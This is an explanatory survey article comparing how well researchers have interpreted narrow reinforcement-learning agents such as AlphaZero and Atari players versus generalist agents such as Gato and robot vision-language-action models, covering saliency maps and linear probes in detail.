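# Interpretability of narrow reinforcement-learning agents compared with generalist agents

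## Narrow agents, generalist agents and what it means to understand one

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design a network's training but not the mechanism that results, and that they seldom know how the finished network works. Most interpretability research concerns networks that process images or text. A smaller body of work studies agents, which are networks that choose one action after another in a game, a simulated world or the physical world. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

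Within that smaller body of work, researchers have looked most closely at narrow agents, each trained on one game or task. They have explained far less about generalist agents, single networks that perform many different tasks. The transparency gap is the difference in how deeply they have explained the two kinds so far. Agents of any kind received little attention for years. *200 COP in MI*, a post in a series on open research problems that began in December 2022, called reverse-engineering them important and remarked on how little work existed. The shortage lasted longer for robots. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* still described the literature as relatively thin in September 2025.

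The gap may exist because a network that does many things is harder to explain, or simply because generalist agents are larger, harder to get hold of, differently trained and less studied. People concerned with AI safety want to know which because the most capable AI systems are general, and methods that work only on a chess player or a maze solver would give no assurance about them. They worry particularly about goal misgeneralization, which tests in familiar situations can miss. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a fault in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

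### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

Langosco and colleagues trained a small agent that is a good example, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied its internals in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent moves a mouse through a maze that contains a piece of cheese. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and chooses one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay put. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward of 10. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated mazes.

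The network learned by reinforcement learning, so nobody showed it a correct route. In supervised learning, a network learns from a database of examples with the right answers attached. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions generate the examples, as Plaat (2026) explains in the textbook *Learning to Play*. This creates a dilemma, because an agent that always repeats the best route it has found will never find a shorter one, while an agent that keeps trying new routes wastes many steps.

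An agent's policy is the function that maps what it observes to its choice of action, usually by giving each action a probability. At a junction, the maze agent's policy might assign 0.7 to going up, 0.2 to going right and the remaining 0.1 to the other three actions combined.

A second function, the value function, estimates how much reward lies ahead. Rewards that come later usually count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and a mouse that takes the shortest route, the square next to the cheese has a value of 10, the square before it 9, and the one before that 8.1. The agent has to learn these numbers. One standard method, temporal difference learning, corrects the value of each square after every move:

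V(s) ← V(s) + α[R′ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the square the mouse has left, s′ the square it has reached, R′ the reward for the move, and α the size of the correction. Suppose every value starts at zero and α is 0.5. When the mouse first steps onto the cheese, the value of the square next to the cheese rises from 0 to 5. On the next run, the value of the square before that one rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25 when the mouse leaves it, and the final step then raises the value of the square next to the cheese to 7.5. Over many runs, the reward at the end of the corridor changes the values all the way back to the start.

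The maze agent's training combined both functions in a method called actor-critic. The critic is the value function and the actor is the policy. Training shifts the actor towards actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate. After training, only the actor is needed to choose moves, so explaining the agent's behaviour means explaining the actor. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, the network outputs both move probabilities and an expected result, and a separate search procedure uses them to look ahead before each move. Explaining the network therefore explains only part of how AlphaZero plays.

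In all these agents, the functions are neural networks. The maze agent's network has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. It has 3.5 million parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives, so the activations change with every image. About halfway through the network, a single image produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers.

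Those numbers are unlabelled, so interpretability researchers search them for features, which are patterns in the activations that represent something identifiable, such as the position of the cheese. A feature is often a direction. If the 32,768 activations are the coordinates of a point, moving that point along some line may correspond to moving the cheese to the right.

### What the contrast between narrow and generalist bundles together

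*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a distribution over actions, π(a | h, g), where h is the history of what the agent has observed and done, and g is the task. A generalist agent is a single policy that has to earn high average reward across many tasks g and many environments e. For a narrow agent, g never changes, so it can be dropped from the formula. The maze agent is narrow in this sense, even though its environment took 100,000 forms.

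A general learning method can also produce narrow agents. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm and network design to train AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game, so the one that plays chess cannot play Go.

Narrow and generalist agents usually differ in several ways at once, including the number of tasks, the variety of levels and the source of learning. Many generalist agents learn by imitation, which means copying recorded actions, instead of by reward. Some are also pretrained, which means the network learned from a large stock of text or images before it learned to act. Most generalist agents are also much bigger than narrow ones.

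The table compares eight agents, or families of agents, on these properties. The Atari agent is the simple network that learned in 2013 to play video games from screen pixels. The Capture the Flag agent plays a team game in a three-dimensional arena. XLand is a simulated world with a vast range of generated tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes the agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained there. Gato is a DeepMind network that plays games, captions images and controls a robot arm. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns images and an instruction into movements. Language-model agents are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line.

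| Agent | Tasks for one network | Variety of levels | Learns to act from | Pretraining | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | One | One starting position | Reward, by playing itself | None | About 24 million |
| Atari agent | One game | Mostly fixed | Reward | None | Around a million |
| Maze agent | One | 100,000 generated mazes | Reward | None | 3.5 million |
| Capture the Flag agent | One game | Generated maps, changing players | Reward | None | Millions |
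| XLand agent | Over 10⁴⁰ possible, goal given as input | Generated worlds and rules | Reward, with early guidance from a smaller agent | None outside XLand | 265 million to over 500 million |
| Gato | Hundreds | Differs by task | Imitation | None; text and images mixed into training | 1.2 billion |
| Robot VLAs | Many, given as instructions | Varied scenes and objects | Mostly imitation | Usually a vision-language model | Usually billions |
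| Language-model agents | Open-ended, given in a prompt | Very wide | Fine-tuning and reward | Internet text | Billions or more |

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with 20 blocks of two convolutional layers. Each layer applies 256 filters of 3 by 3 to 256 channels, so AlphaZero has 20 × 2 × 256 × 256 × 9, or 23.6 million, parameters, not counting the small layers at either end.

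AlphaZero and a robot VLA differ in every column of the table, so if researchers understand AlphaZero better, comparing the two cannot show which difference is responsible. Some of the middle rows are more useful. The XLand agent faces an enormous number of tasks but, like the maze agent, learned from reward without any outside text or images. Gato also performs many tasks, but it learned by imitation. The Capture the Flag agent plays a single game on a great variety of maps. The table has no narrow agent with billions of parameters, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of generality. It also leaves out other differences, such as who can obtain the network and how many people have tried to explain it.

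### Four grades of understanding

"Understanding" an agent can mean several things. Sharkey and colleagues set a high standard, which is to know enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Few studies of agents aim for all of that, and most support something more limited. Their claims can be of four kinds: that information is present in the network, that the information causes behaviour, that the network follows a particular algorithm, or that the agent will behave in a certain way in a new situation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability papers often draw causal conclusions from correlation alone.

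To show that information is present, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen concept from the activations. The probe has to succeed on examples it did not see in training, and it needs controls. McGrath and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board position, to see whether the network had made the concept any easier to read, and trained other probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe could not fit just anything. The examples also need to vary enough to separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues mainly studied had trained only on mazes with the cheese in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right corner, so a probe for "cheese" built from those mazes alone might be detecting the corner. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an observation that most affect the output, are looser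 evidence because they don't show what the network computes from those parts.

Even a good probe does not show that the network uses the information. An earlier layer might encode a different concept that influences both the activations and the action. To test whether the activations affect the behaviour, an experimenter has to change them while leaving the rest of the computation alone. Joshi and colleagues write this as a comparison between p(y), the usual distribution of outputs, and p(y | do(h := h̃)), the distribution when the experimenter sets the activations h to a chosen value h̃. A common version is activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. If certain activations in the maze agent carry the position of the cheese, then patching them in from a different maze should change little when the cheese is in the same place, and should redirect the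 mouse when it is elsewhere. Both tests are needed because almost any large enough change to a network will alter what it does. The conclusion also holds only for the conditions tested, and other mechanisms may contribute as much or more.

Even if the patching works, it would still be unclear how the network gets from the position of the cheese to a move. It might trace paths outward from the cheese through the corridors, as route-finding software does, or it might steer roughly toward the cheese and turn aside at walls. Either network would respond to the patch. To describe the algorithm, researchers have to follow three steps that Sharkey and colleagues lay out: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Good tests include predicting what happens when a part is removed, explaining the agent's odd failures, and replacing a part with a hand-built substitute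 that does the same job. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have commonly treated the proposal as the conclusion.

A prediction about behaviour in new situations has to be made before anyone runs the agent there. For the maze agent, one such prediction is whether the mouse will head for the cheese or the top right corner when the two are far apart. The situations have to differ from training in a way that matters, and the prediction has to beat a simple baseline, such as always guessing the more common outcome.

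An experiment on small language-type networks suggests that one of these four, prediction, is possible without all of the other three. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 networks to judge strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires the brackets to nest properly. Li and colleagues examined the networks' attention patterns, which record how strongly a network draws on each part of its input, only on familiar strings. Certain patterns still predicted which rule a network would follow on strings where the two rules disagree. But when the researchers disabled the parts of the networks that produced these patterns, they found that some of those parts worked against the rule the patterns predicted. The patterns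 could therefore predict a network's behavior even when the obvious causal explanation, that these parts helped it follow the rule, was wrong.

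## Saliency maps: which parts of the screen affect an agent's choice

Saliency maps are the most common way of explaining agents that see images, according to *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021). Most of the experiments have used Atari 2600 games (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), usually with a separate network for each game, so the evidence is mainly about narrow agents.

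### How to make a saliency map

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, hid a small part of the screen, ran the network again and measured how much its output changed. They blurred the part instead of covering it with a grey square, because a square has edges and a colour of its own, to which the network might respond. If I is the current frame and A is a blurred copy of it, the altered frame is

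Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

M is a mask with values close to 1 at the pixel (i, j) and close to 0 further away, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with one soft smudge. The score for that location is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(Φ)‖²

Here π_u is the list of logits, the raw scores (one per action) that the network converts into probabilities. The agents had a memory of earlier frames, which Greydanus and colleagues did not alter. They repeated the procedure at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80-by-80 frame, which takes 256 runs of the network, and overlaid the scores on the frame in blue. For a second map, in red, they measured the change in the critic's value estimate instead of the logits.

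Suppose an agent has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for left, right and stay, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0. The agent now prefers right, and the score is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. If blurring another region raised all three logits by 1, the score would be higher, at 1.5, even though the action probabilities would stay the same. Those probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

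Before this, most researchers had used gradient maps, also called Jacobian maps, which show how fast the network's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. These maps take much less computation because they need only one backward pass through the network. Greydanus and colleagues found them hard to read, and suggested that this is because such tiny changes need not correspond to anything that could happen in a realistic picture.

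Object maps score whole objects, such as a ghost or pellet, rather than smaller parts of the screen. The researcher finds the objects in a frame by comparing it with stored templates, paints over one object with the background colour, and measures the change in the estimated value of an action. The scores are easier to interpret, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as an object.

Some networks also have attention built in, and researchers can draw the attention weights as a map without altering the image. The weights describe only one stage of the computation, so they may not match how much the final action depends on each part of the image. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) nevertheless found a good match between one such agent's attention maps and perturbation maps made by Greydanus's method.

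### What the maps suggested about three Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout until they played well above human level. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. In the saliency maps, the agent's choices while lining up this shot depended almost entirely on its own paddle and not on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent was completely predictable. From the play alone, it had looked as if the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top.

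The Space Invaders agent seemed to pick out individual aliens before shooting at them, rather than spraying shots at dense groups. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tunnel's location went from not salient to salient within a single frame, and stayed salient until the tunnel was finished.

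The best evidence for the method comes from a test in which Greydanus and colleagues already knew which pixels mattered. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, which encoded an expert agent's top-ranked move, and trained new agents to copy the expert. A control group got hint pixels with random values. After 3 million frames, both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the two groups in all three games. This shows that the method can find an important region, but not how often it marks unimportant ones.

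They then showed videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, to 31 students, and asked which had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent relying on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Before seeing the maps, 67.7% of the students said the agent relying on hints used the ball. After seeing them, the same percentage said it mainly used the hint pixels. All the students watched the plain videos first, so a second look may have helped a little. Even with the maps, about four in ten did not choose the control agent.

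Saliency maps also helped diagnose agents that played badly. In the maps, several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to follow the corridors of the maze and ignore the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty.

### Testing a map by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check the explanations they draw from saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. None of the eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues had such evidence. Some claims were hardly testable, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

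One of the three tested claims comes from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. To test this, they placed an extra pellet next to a route the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it.

Atrey and colleagues turned this kind of check into a general method. The game would never produce a blurred frame, so the network's response to one may be a poor guide to normal play. They therefore changed the state of the game and let the game draw the new frame. They used ToyBox, a set of versions of Atari games in which researchers can move any object or change any number. They also rewrote each claim in a fixed form: concept X is salient, so the agent has learned representation Y, which results in behaviour Z. If the claim is right, the concept should remain salient after any change that leaves it intact.

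Atrey and colleagues found that the saliency of a tunnel through the bricks in Breakout depended on its position. Tunnels were often bright in their maps, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at them. If the agent were simply responding to the tunnel, sliding the whole pattern of bricks sideways should have left the tunnel's saliency about the same. Instead, its saliency weakened when they moved the bricks left and grew when they moved them right. The paddle happened to be on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern did not come back.

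This does not refute what Greydanus and colleagues wrote about their own Breakout agent, which had a different design. Atrey and colleagues also measured only whether the tunnel stayed salient, not whether the agent still sent the ball through it. But a bright tunnel on a saliency map is not enough to conclude that an agent understands tunnels in general.

Two claims about Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies, did no better. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player, so perhaps the agent used it to keep its place along a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score by resetting it to zero from time to time, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency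 of the score hardly changed. For object maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly marked the score as important, but they were almost no help in working out how, or how much, it affected the agent.

The other claim was that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies. To someone watching the maps, enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached. When Atrey and colleagues measured this over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and object saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with no consistent direction. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations were all close to zero. In perturbation maps, by contrast, closer enemies were somewhat more salient in ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers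 moved the enemies.

For these reasons they called saliency maps exploratory, meaning that the maps can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. A map highlights pixels, but people want explanations about things like tunnels and enemies, and the same bright patch can fit several explanations. In the Amidar case, an agent that had learned that a rising score means reward could produce the same map as one that looked up its next move from the score.

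### Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Huber and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reflect what an agent's network has learned. If they do, replacing the learned parameters with random ones should change the maps. The researchers did this to agents for four Atari games, starting with the output layer and working backwards. At each step they compared the new maps with the originals, using 1,000 frames per game and five kinds of perturbation map.

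Most of the maps changed a great deal, as they should, but those from Greydanus's method stayed fairly similar when Huber and colleagues scrambled the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of action. They traced this to the method's formula, which adds up the changes for all the actions. When they counted only the change for the action the agent had chosen, the maps became far more sensitive to the scrambling. The fix is easy, but researchers had already used the original method for several years.

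Huber and colleagues also started from a completely hidden frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with the most salient. If a map is accurate, the agent's original output should return quickly. No method did well on every version of this test. One version hid the frame with random noise and measured the advantage of the chosen action, which is how much better that action is than the agent's average option. In that version, randomly generated maps scored slightly higher than all the real ones in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The results varied so much from frame to frame that these small differences mean little, but a useful method ought to beat random maps easily. The best method also depended on what the map was meant to explain. One method that explained the choice of action well never highlighted the on-screen score in the maps they examined, whereas methods that also reflect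 how good the situation is regularly did.

### Comparing Atari agents trained in different ways

An advantage of Atari is that researchers can keep the game the same and change the training. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) made this easier by releasing agents trained with several algorithms, along with code for examining them. Comparing agents trained differently on the same game can separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the task.

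Saliency maps have so far produced suggestive patterns. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls earlier uses of saliency in this field mainly exploratory. It describes one study in which agents' maps grew more similar to records of where human players look, and the agents with more human-like maps tended to play better. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an agent rewarded for curiosity with a standard one. The curious agent's maps gradually concentrated on platform edges and collectable items, while the standard agent's stayed diffuse. But the maps were compared by eye, and the two agents were chosen because they differed so much.

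### Gato's attention maps and task clusters

Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) introduced Gato, the first prominent generalist agent, in *A Generalist Agent*, and mapped its attention weights over images from eight tasks, including Pong, Breakout, a simulated running animal and a robot arm stacking blocks. They report that the attention follows the objects that matter for each task. However, they selected the attention heads (separate units that compute attention) by hand, all from the first layer, because those maps were the easiest to interpret. Many layers of computation lie between that layer and Gato's choice of action. The maps show that some heads follow relevant objects in several very different tasks, but they do not show that Gato's actions depend on those heads.

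Reed and colleagues also plotted how Gato represents 11 different tasks. They sampled 100 episodes of each task, took a stretch of 128 tokens (the small pieces into which Gato divides its input) from every episode, and averaged the activations halfway through the network. They then reduced each average to a point in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. Episodes of the same task formed clusters, and related tasks lay near each other. A task that Gato had never trained on, swinging up a pole on a cart, also landed next to a similar one.

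This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Atari frames, robot data and text already differ so much that they might form clusters in almost any network. A comparison with the raw inputs, or with an untrained copy of Gato, would show how much of the grouping came from learning, but Reed and colleagues do not include one with the plot. They also did not change anything inside the network to test whether the clusters affect behaviour.

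The Minecraft agent VPT falls somewhere between narrow and generalist agents. It learned to imitate people from 70,000 hours of video, then learned by reward to make a diamond pickaxe, a task with many steps. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that it attended mostly to the last few frames and a few key moments further back in its six-second memory. They suggested that these moments help it track its progress, but called this speculative.

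Jucys and colleagues changed the game by making a villager in brown clothes stand still under some leaves. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree. Atrey and colleagues recommend this kind of intervention, but the idea for it came from prior knowledge that vision networks often recognise objects by incidental features, not from a saliency map. Jucys and colleagues also warn against relying on single episodes, because after once seeing the agent throw away its logs, they needed more than 500 further episodes to see it happen again.

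### Saliency in robot policies

Researchers have recently made many saliency and attention maps of VLAs and similar policies. Several of the results give reason for caution about attention in particular. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) presents a driving policy with strong attention to the sky, and attributes this to the network using those patches to hold spare attention or store general information, not to steer. *ActGaze* (2026) reports that a robot policy's attention was scattered compared with the regions that mattered when researchers altered parts of the image. Conversely, in *STAR* (2026), a change to the network made the robot's actions more sensitive to the key object without visibly shifting its attention.

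In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough test, using π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, after further training on simulated tasks. Their method resembles Greydanus's, except that they blurred many randomly chosen patches at once, 100 times per frame. Each time, they measured the squared change in the robot's predicted movement and attributed it to the blurred patches. They then calculated the fraction of the most influential patches that lay in irrelevant parts of the scene, such as the background. Across 41 tasks, 23 of them new to the robot, this fraction had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so a policy that relied more on irrelevant parts of the scene usually did worse.

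That correlation is strong, and it would be useful if it held for other policies. But it mixes familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so unfamiliarity might both lower the success rate and make the robot more sensitive to the background. Zhang and colleagues also tried five cutoffs for "most influential" and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation.

Zhang and colleagues also altered the background in 1,000 recorded episodes and checked whether the map changed most when the robot's movement changed most. The correlations were between 0.64 and 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. These are much higher than the correlations Atrey and colleagues found for the Amidar score, but the tests are quite different. Zhang and colleagues compared single predicted movements on edited recordings, so their test left out how each movement would affect the rest of the episode. *IMPACT-VLA*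 (2026) includes those effects by rerunning whole episodes from the same starting position with some inputs replaced, and counting how often the robot still succeeds. However, its results measure the importance of kinds of input at different stages of a task, not of particular objects.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, came closest to testing an explanation that someone might draw from a map. In π0.5 and another VLA, OpenVLA, attention fell on the regions relevant to the task, which might suggest that the robots were following their instructions. But when Shi and colleagues edited the images and instructions, the robots often ignored small changes in meaning. They seemed to be repeating movements suited to the scene, more than acting on the details of what they had been told. (Shi and colleagues also blocked attention inside the networks, an approach that belongs with the other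 interventions on robot policies.)

None of these multi-task policies has passed a counterfactual test like Atrey's, and few narrow agents have. Such a test starts with a claim based on a saliency map, changes the scene while keeping the relevant concept intact, and checks whether both the map and the behaviour respond as the claim predicts. For both kinds of agent, a good perturbation map can show that a region of the image influences the action, but not why. Researchers have made more maps of narrow agents, and for longer, without gaining a much deeper understanding from them, so saliency contributes little to the transparency gap between narrow and generalist agents. Generality doesn't seem to prevent a better test, because researchers can move a robot's cup in a simulator just as they can move the bricks in Breakout.

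## Probing: which concepts can be read from an agent's activations

Unlike saliency maps, probes can test whether a network's activations encode a particular concept, such as a threat to the king. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero, which had learned chess without seeing human games, and found many of the concepts human players use.

### How a linear probe works

Mobility is a chess concept that measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's. To test whether a network represents it, researchers collect many positions and have a program calculate the mobility score c of each one. They then run the positions through the network and record the activations z at one layer. A linear probe estimates the score by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results:

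g(z) = w · z + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. McGrath and colleagues chose the values that made the following loss as small as possible over N training positions:

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

The squared differences measure how far the probe's estimates are from the true scores. The rest is a penalty on large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its strength. Suppose two positions have scores of 3 and −1, and the probe estimates 2.5 and −0.5. The average squared error is 0.25. If the only nonzero weights are 2 and −1, b is 0 and λ is 0.01, the penalty adds 0.03 and the loss is 0.28. Adding 60 more weights of 0.5 might fit both positions perfectly, but the penalty alone would then be 0.33, so the simpler probe has the lower loss. AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations at each layer McGrath and colleagues probed, so without the penalty,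 some combination of them could easily fit the training positions by chance.

For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a player is in check, they passed the weighted sum through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. They then scored every probe on fresh positions. For numerical concepts the score was

r² = 1 − Σ (c − g(z))² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. An r² of 1 means the probe is always right, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average every time. For yes-or-no concepts they rescaled the accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

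A more powerful probe would not necessarily be better. A program can calculate all these concepts from the board, so a powerful enough probe could do the same without the network. The network can make information about the position easier to use, but it cannot add any. McGrath and colleagues compare this to scrambling the pixels of an image, which preserves the information but makes the picture much harder to understand. A linear probe can compute very little by itself, so its success suggests that the network has already done most of the computation needed to identify the concept.

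Probing still needs controls. McGrath and colleagues probed the raw board, tried to predict random numbers, and probed the same network before training, when its parameters were random. An untrained network turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, and having more numbers to combine can help a probe even if the network has learned nothing. If a probe does better on the trained network than on both the raw board and the random network, training has made the concept easier to read.

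*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applies a different control to an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex, a board game about connecting opposite sides. The paper rearranges the cells of every board in the same random way and subtracts the probe's accuracy on these boards from its accuracy on the real ones. The examples without a concept contain the same pieces as the examples with it, but the relevant pieces are moved at random, so a probe cannot succeed by counting pieces.

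### What AlphaZero's network learned, when and where

McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 games from an archive of human chess, removed duplicate positions, and sampled up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and another 30,000 to test it. They used the same positions for every version of the network, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

Most of the concept values came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for king safety, mobility, threats and other things that players care about. McGrath and colleagues also wrote code for 116 more specific concepts, including pins, forks and details of pawn structure. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 blocks, and repeated this for copies of the network saved at different points in a million training steps. The results for each concept form a grid called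 a what–when–where plot, with layers along one axis and training steps along the other. Two of the controls are at its edges, since layer 0 is the raw board and step 0 is the random network.

Probes could read Stockfish's total score, which combines its formulas into one judgement of who is ahead. From 64,000 training steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers, although it had been very low for the first 16,000 steps. Probes also did well on whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move. Accuracy for the checkmate threat kept rising through the network's layers. McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from AlphaZero's search. (Later experiments on Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, tested for look-ahead more directly.)

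Other concepts, most of them involving pawns, were hard to read. Probes could find some specific threats, but they predicted Stockfish's general threat score with a fairly low r². The number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop scored poorly at every layer, and a few concepts stayed close to zero throughout.

A network may represent a concept even if a probe fails to find it. For example, the network might encode a vulnerable queen in the activations for the square the queen occupies, which could be any of the 64. A probe limited to a few weights would learn the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest. A probe for a concept such as "threats" may also fail because the concept includes Stockfish's weighting of each threat, and AlphaZero's network may weight threats differently.

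Scores for many concepts began to climb at about the same time, around 32,000 training steps. From then on, they typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run gave similar plots. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the study's authors, compared games between different versions of AlphaZero. He judged that its grasp of material, the total worth of each side's pieces, was crude at 16,000 steps and solid at 32,000. This fits a separate analysis by McGrath and colleagues, in which material became a strong predictor of the network's evaluations between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps.

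The later layers are harder to interpret, so even for AlphaZero, probes reveal more about how the network represents a position than about how it chooses a move. Probes for threats and for the difference in material did best at an early layer and much worse afterwards. The network may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. McGrath and colleagues also searched the activations for recurring patterns without labels. They recognised several in the early layers, such as the squares that a player's pieces could reach diagonally, but could not explain most of those in the later layers.

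The probes' mistakes were sometimes informative too. Among the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, McGrath and colleagues found 12 positions that the probe rated as much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search follows an exchange of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network's evaluation has to account for the result. This explanation is plausible, but McGrath and colleagues proposed it after seeing the errors and did not test it separately.

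### Does the network use what a probe can read?

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. This is difficult to test by changing the board because chess concepts are so entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also studies how concepts relate to the network's evaluation of a position. One formula predicts the evaluation using only the differences between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, its weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. In another version, material predicted the evaluation early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. This shows that the network's evaluations follow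 familiar principles. But the formulas use concept values calculated from the board, not the activations, so they cannot show that the information found by a probe contributes to the evaluation.

*Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) also distinguishes between representing a concept and using it. Both of the chess agents it examines represent material advantage, but probing them does not reveal how they use it. The paper recommends choosing concepts that a program can calculate, because artificial examples may have quirks that interfere with the probe. However, this restricts researchers to concepts that someone already knows how to define.

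Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether some of AlphaZero's readable concepts affect its moves. They began by finding a direction v in the activations that separates positions with a concept from positions without it. On fresh positions from a set of strategy puzzles, these directions put the two kinds of position in the right order about 92% of the time. They then pushed the activations towards v:

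z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

Here α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the original activations to replace, β sets the strength of the concept, and ‖ ‖ means a vector's length. The puzzles came in groups of 100, each group with a theme and a list of correct moves. If the network uses the concept, strengthening it should make the network choose the correct move more often.

It did for some settings, and the directions that had separated positions most accurately produced the largest improvement. The formula also shrinks the original activations, which could change the network's choices by itself, but shrinking alone would not easily explain why the more accurate directions helped more. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the network uses at least some of these strategic concepts. It doesn't show that the network uses the hundred or more concepts that McGrath and colleagues probed.

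### Teaching AlphaZero's own concepts to grandmasters

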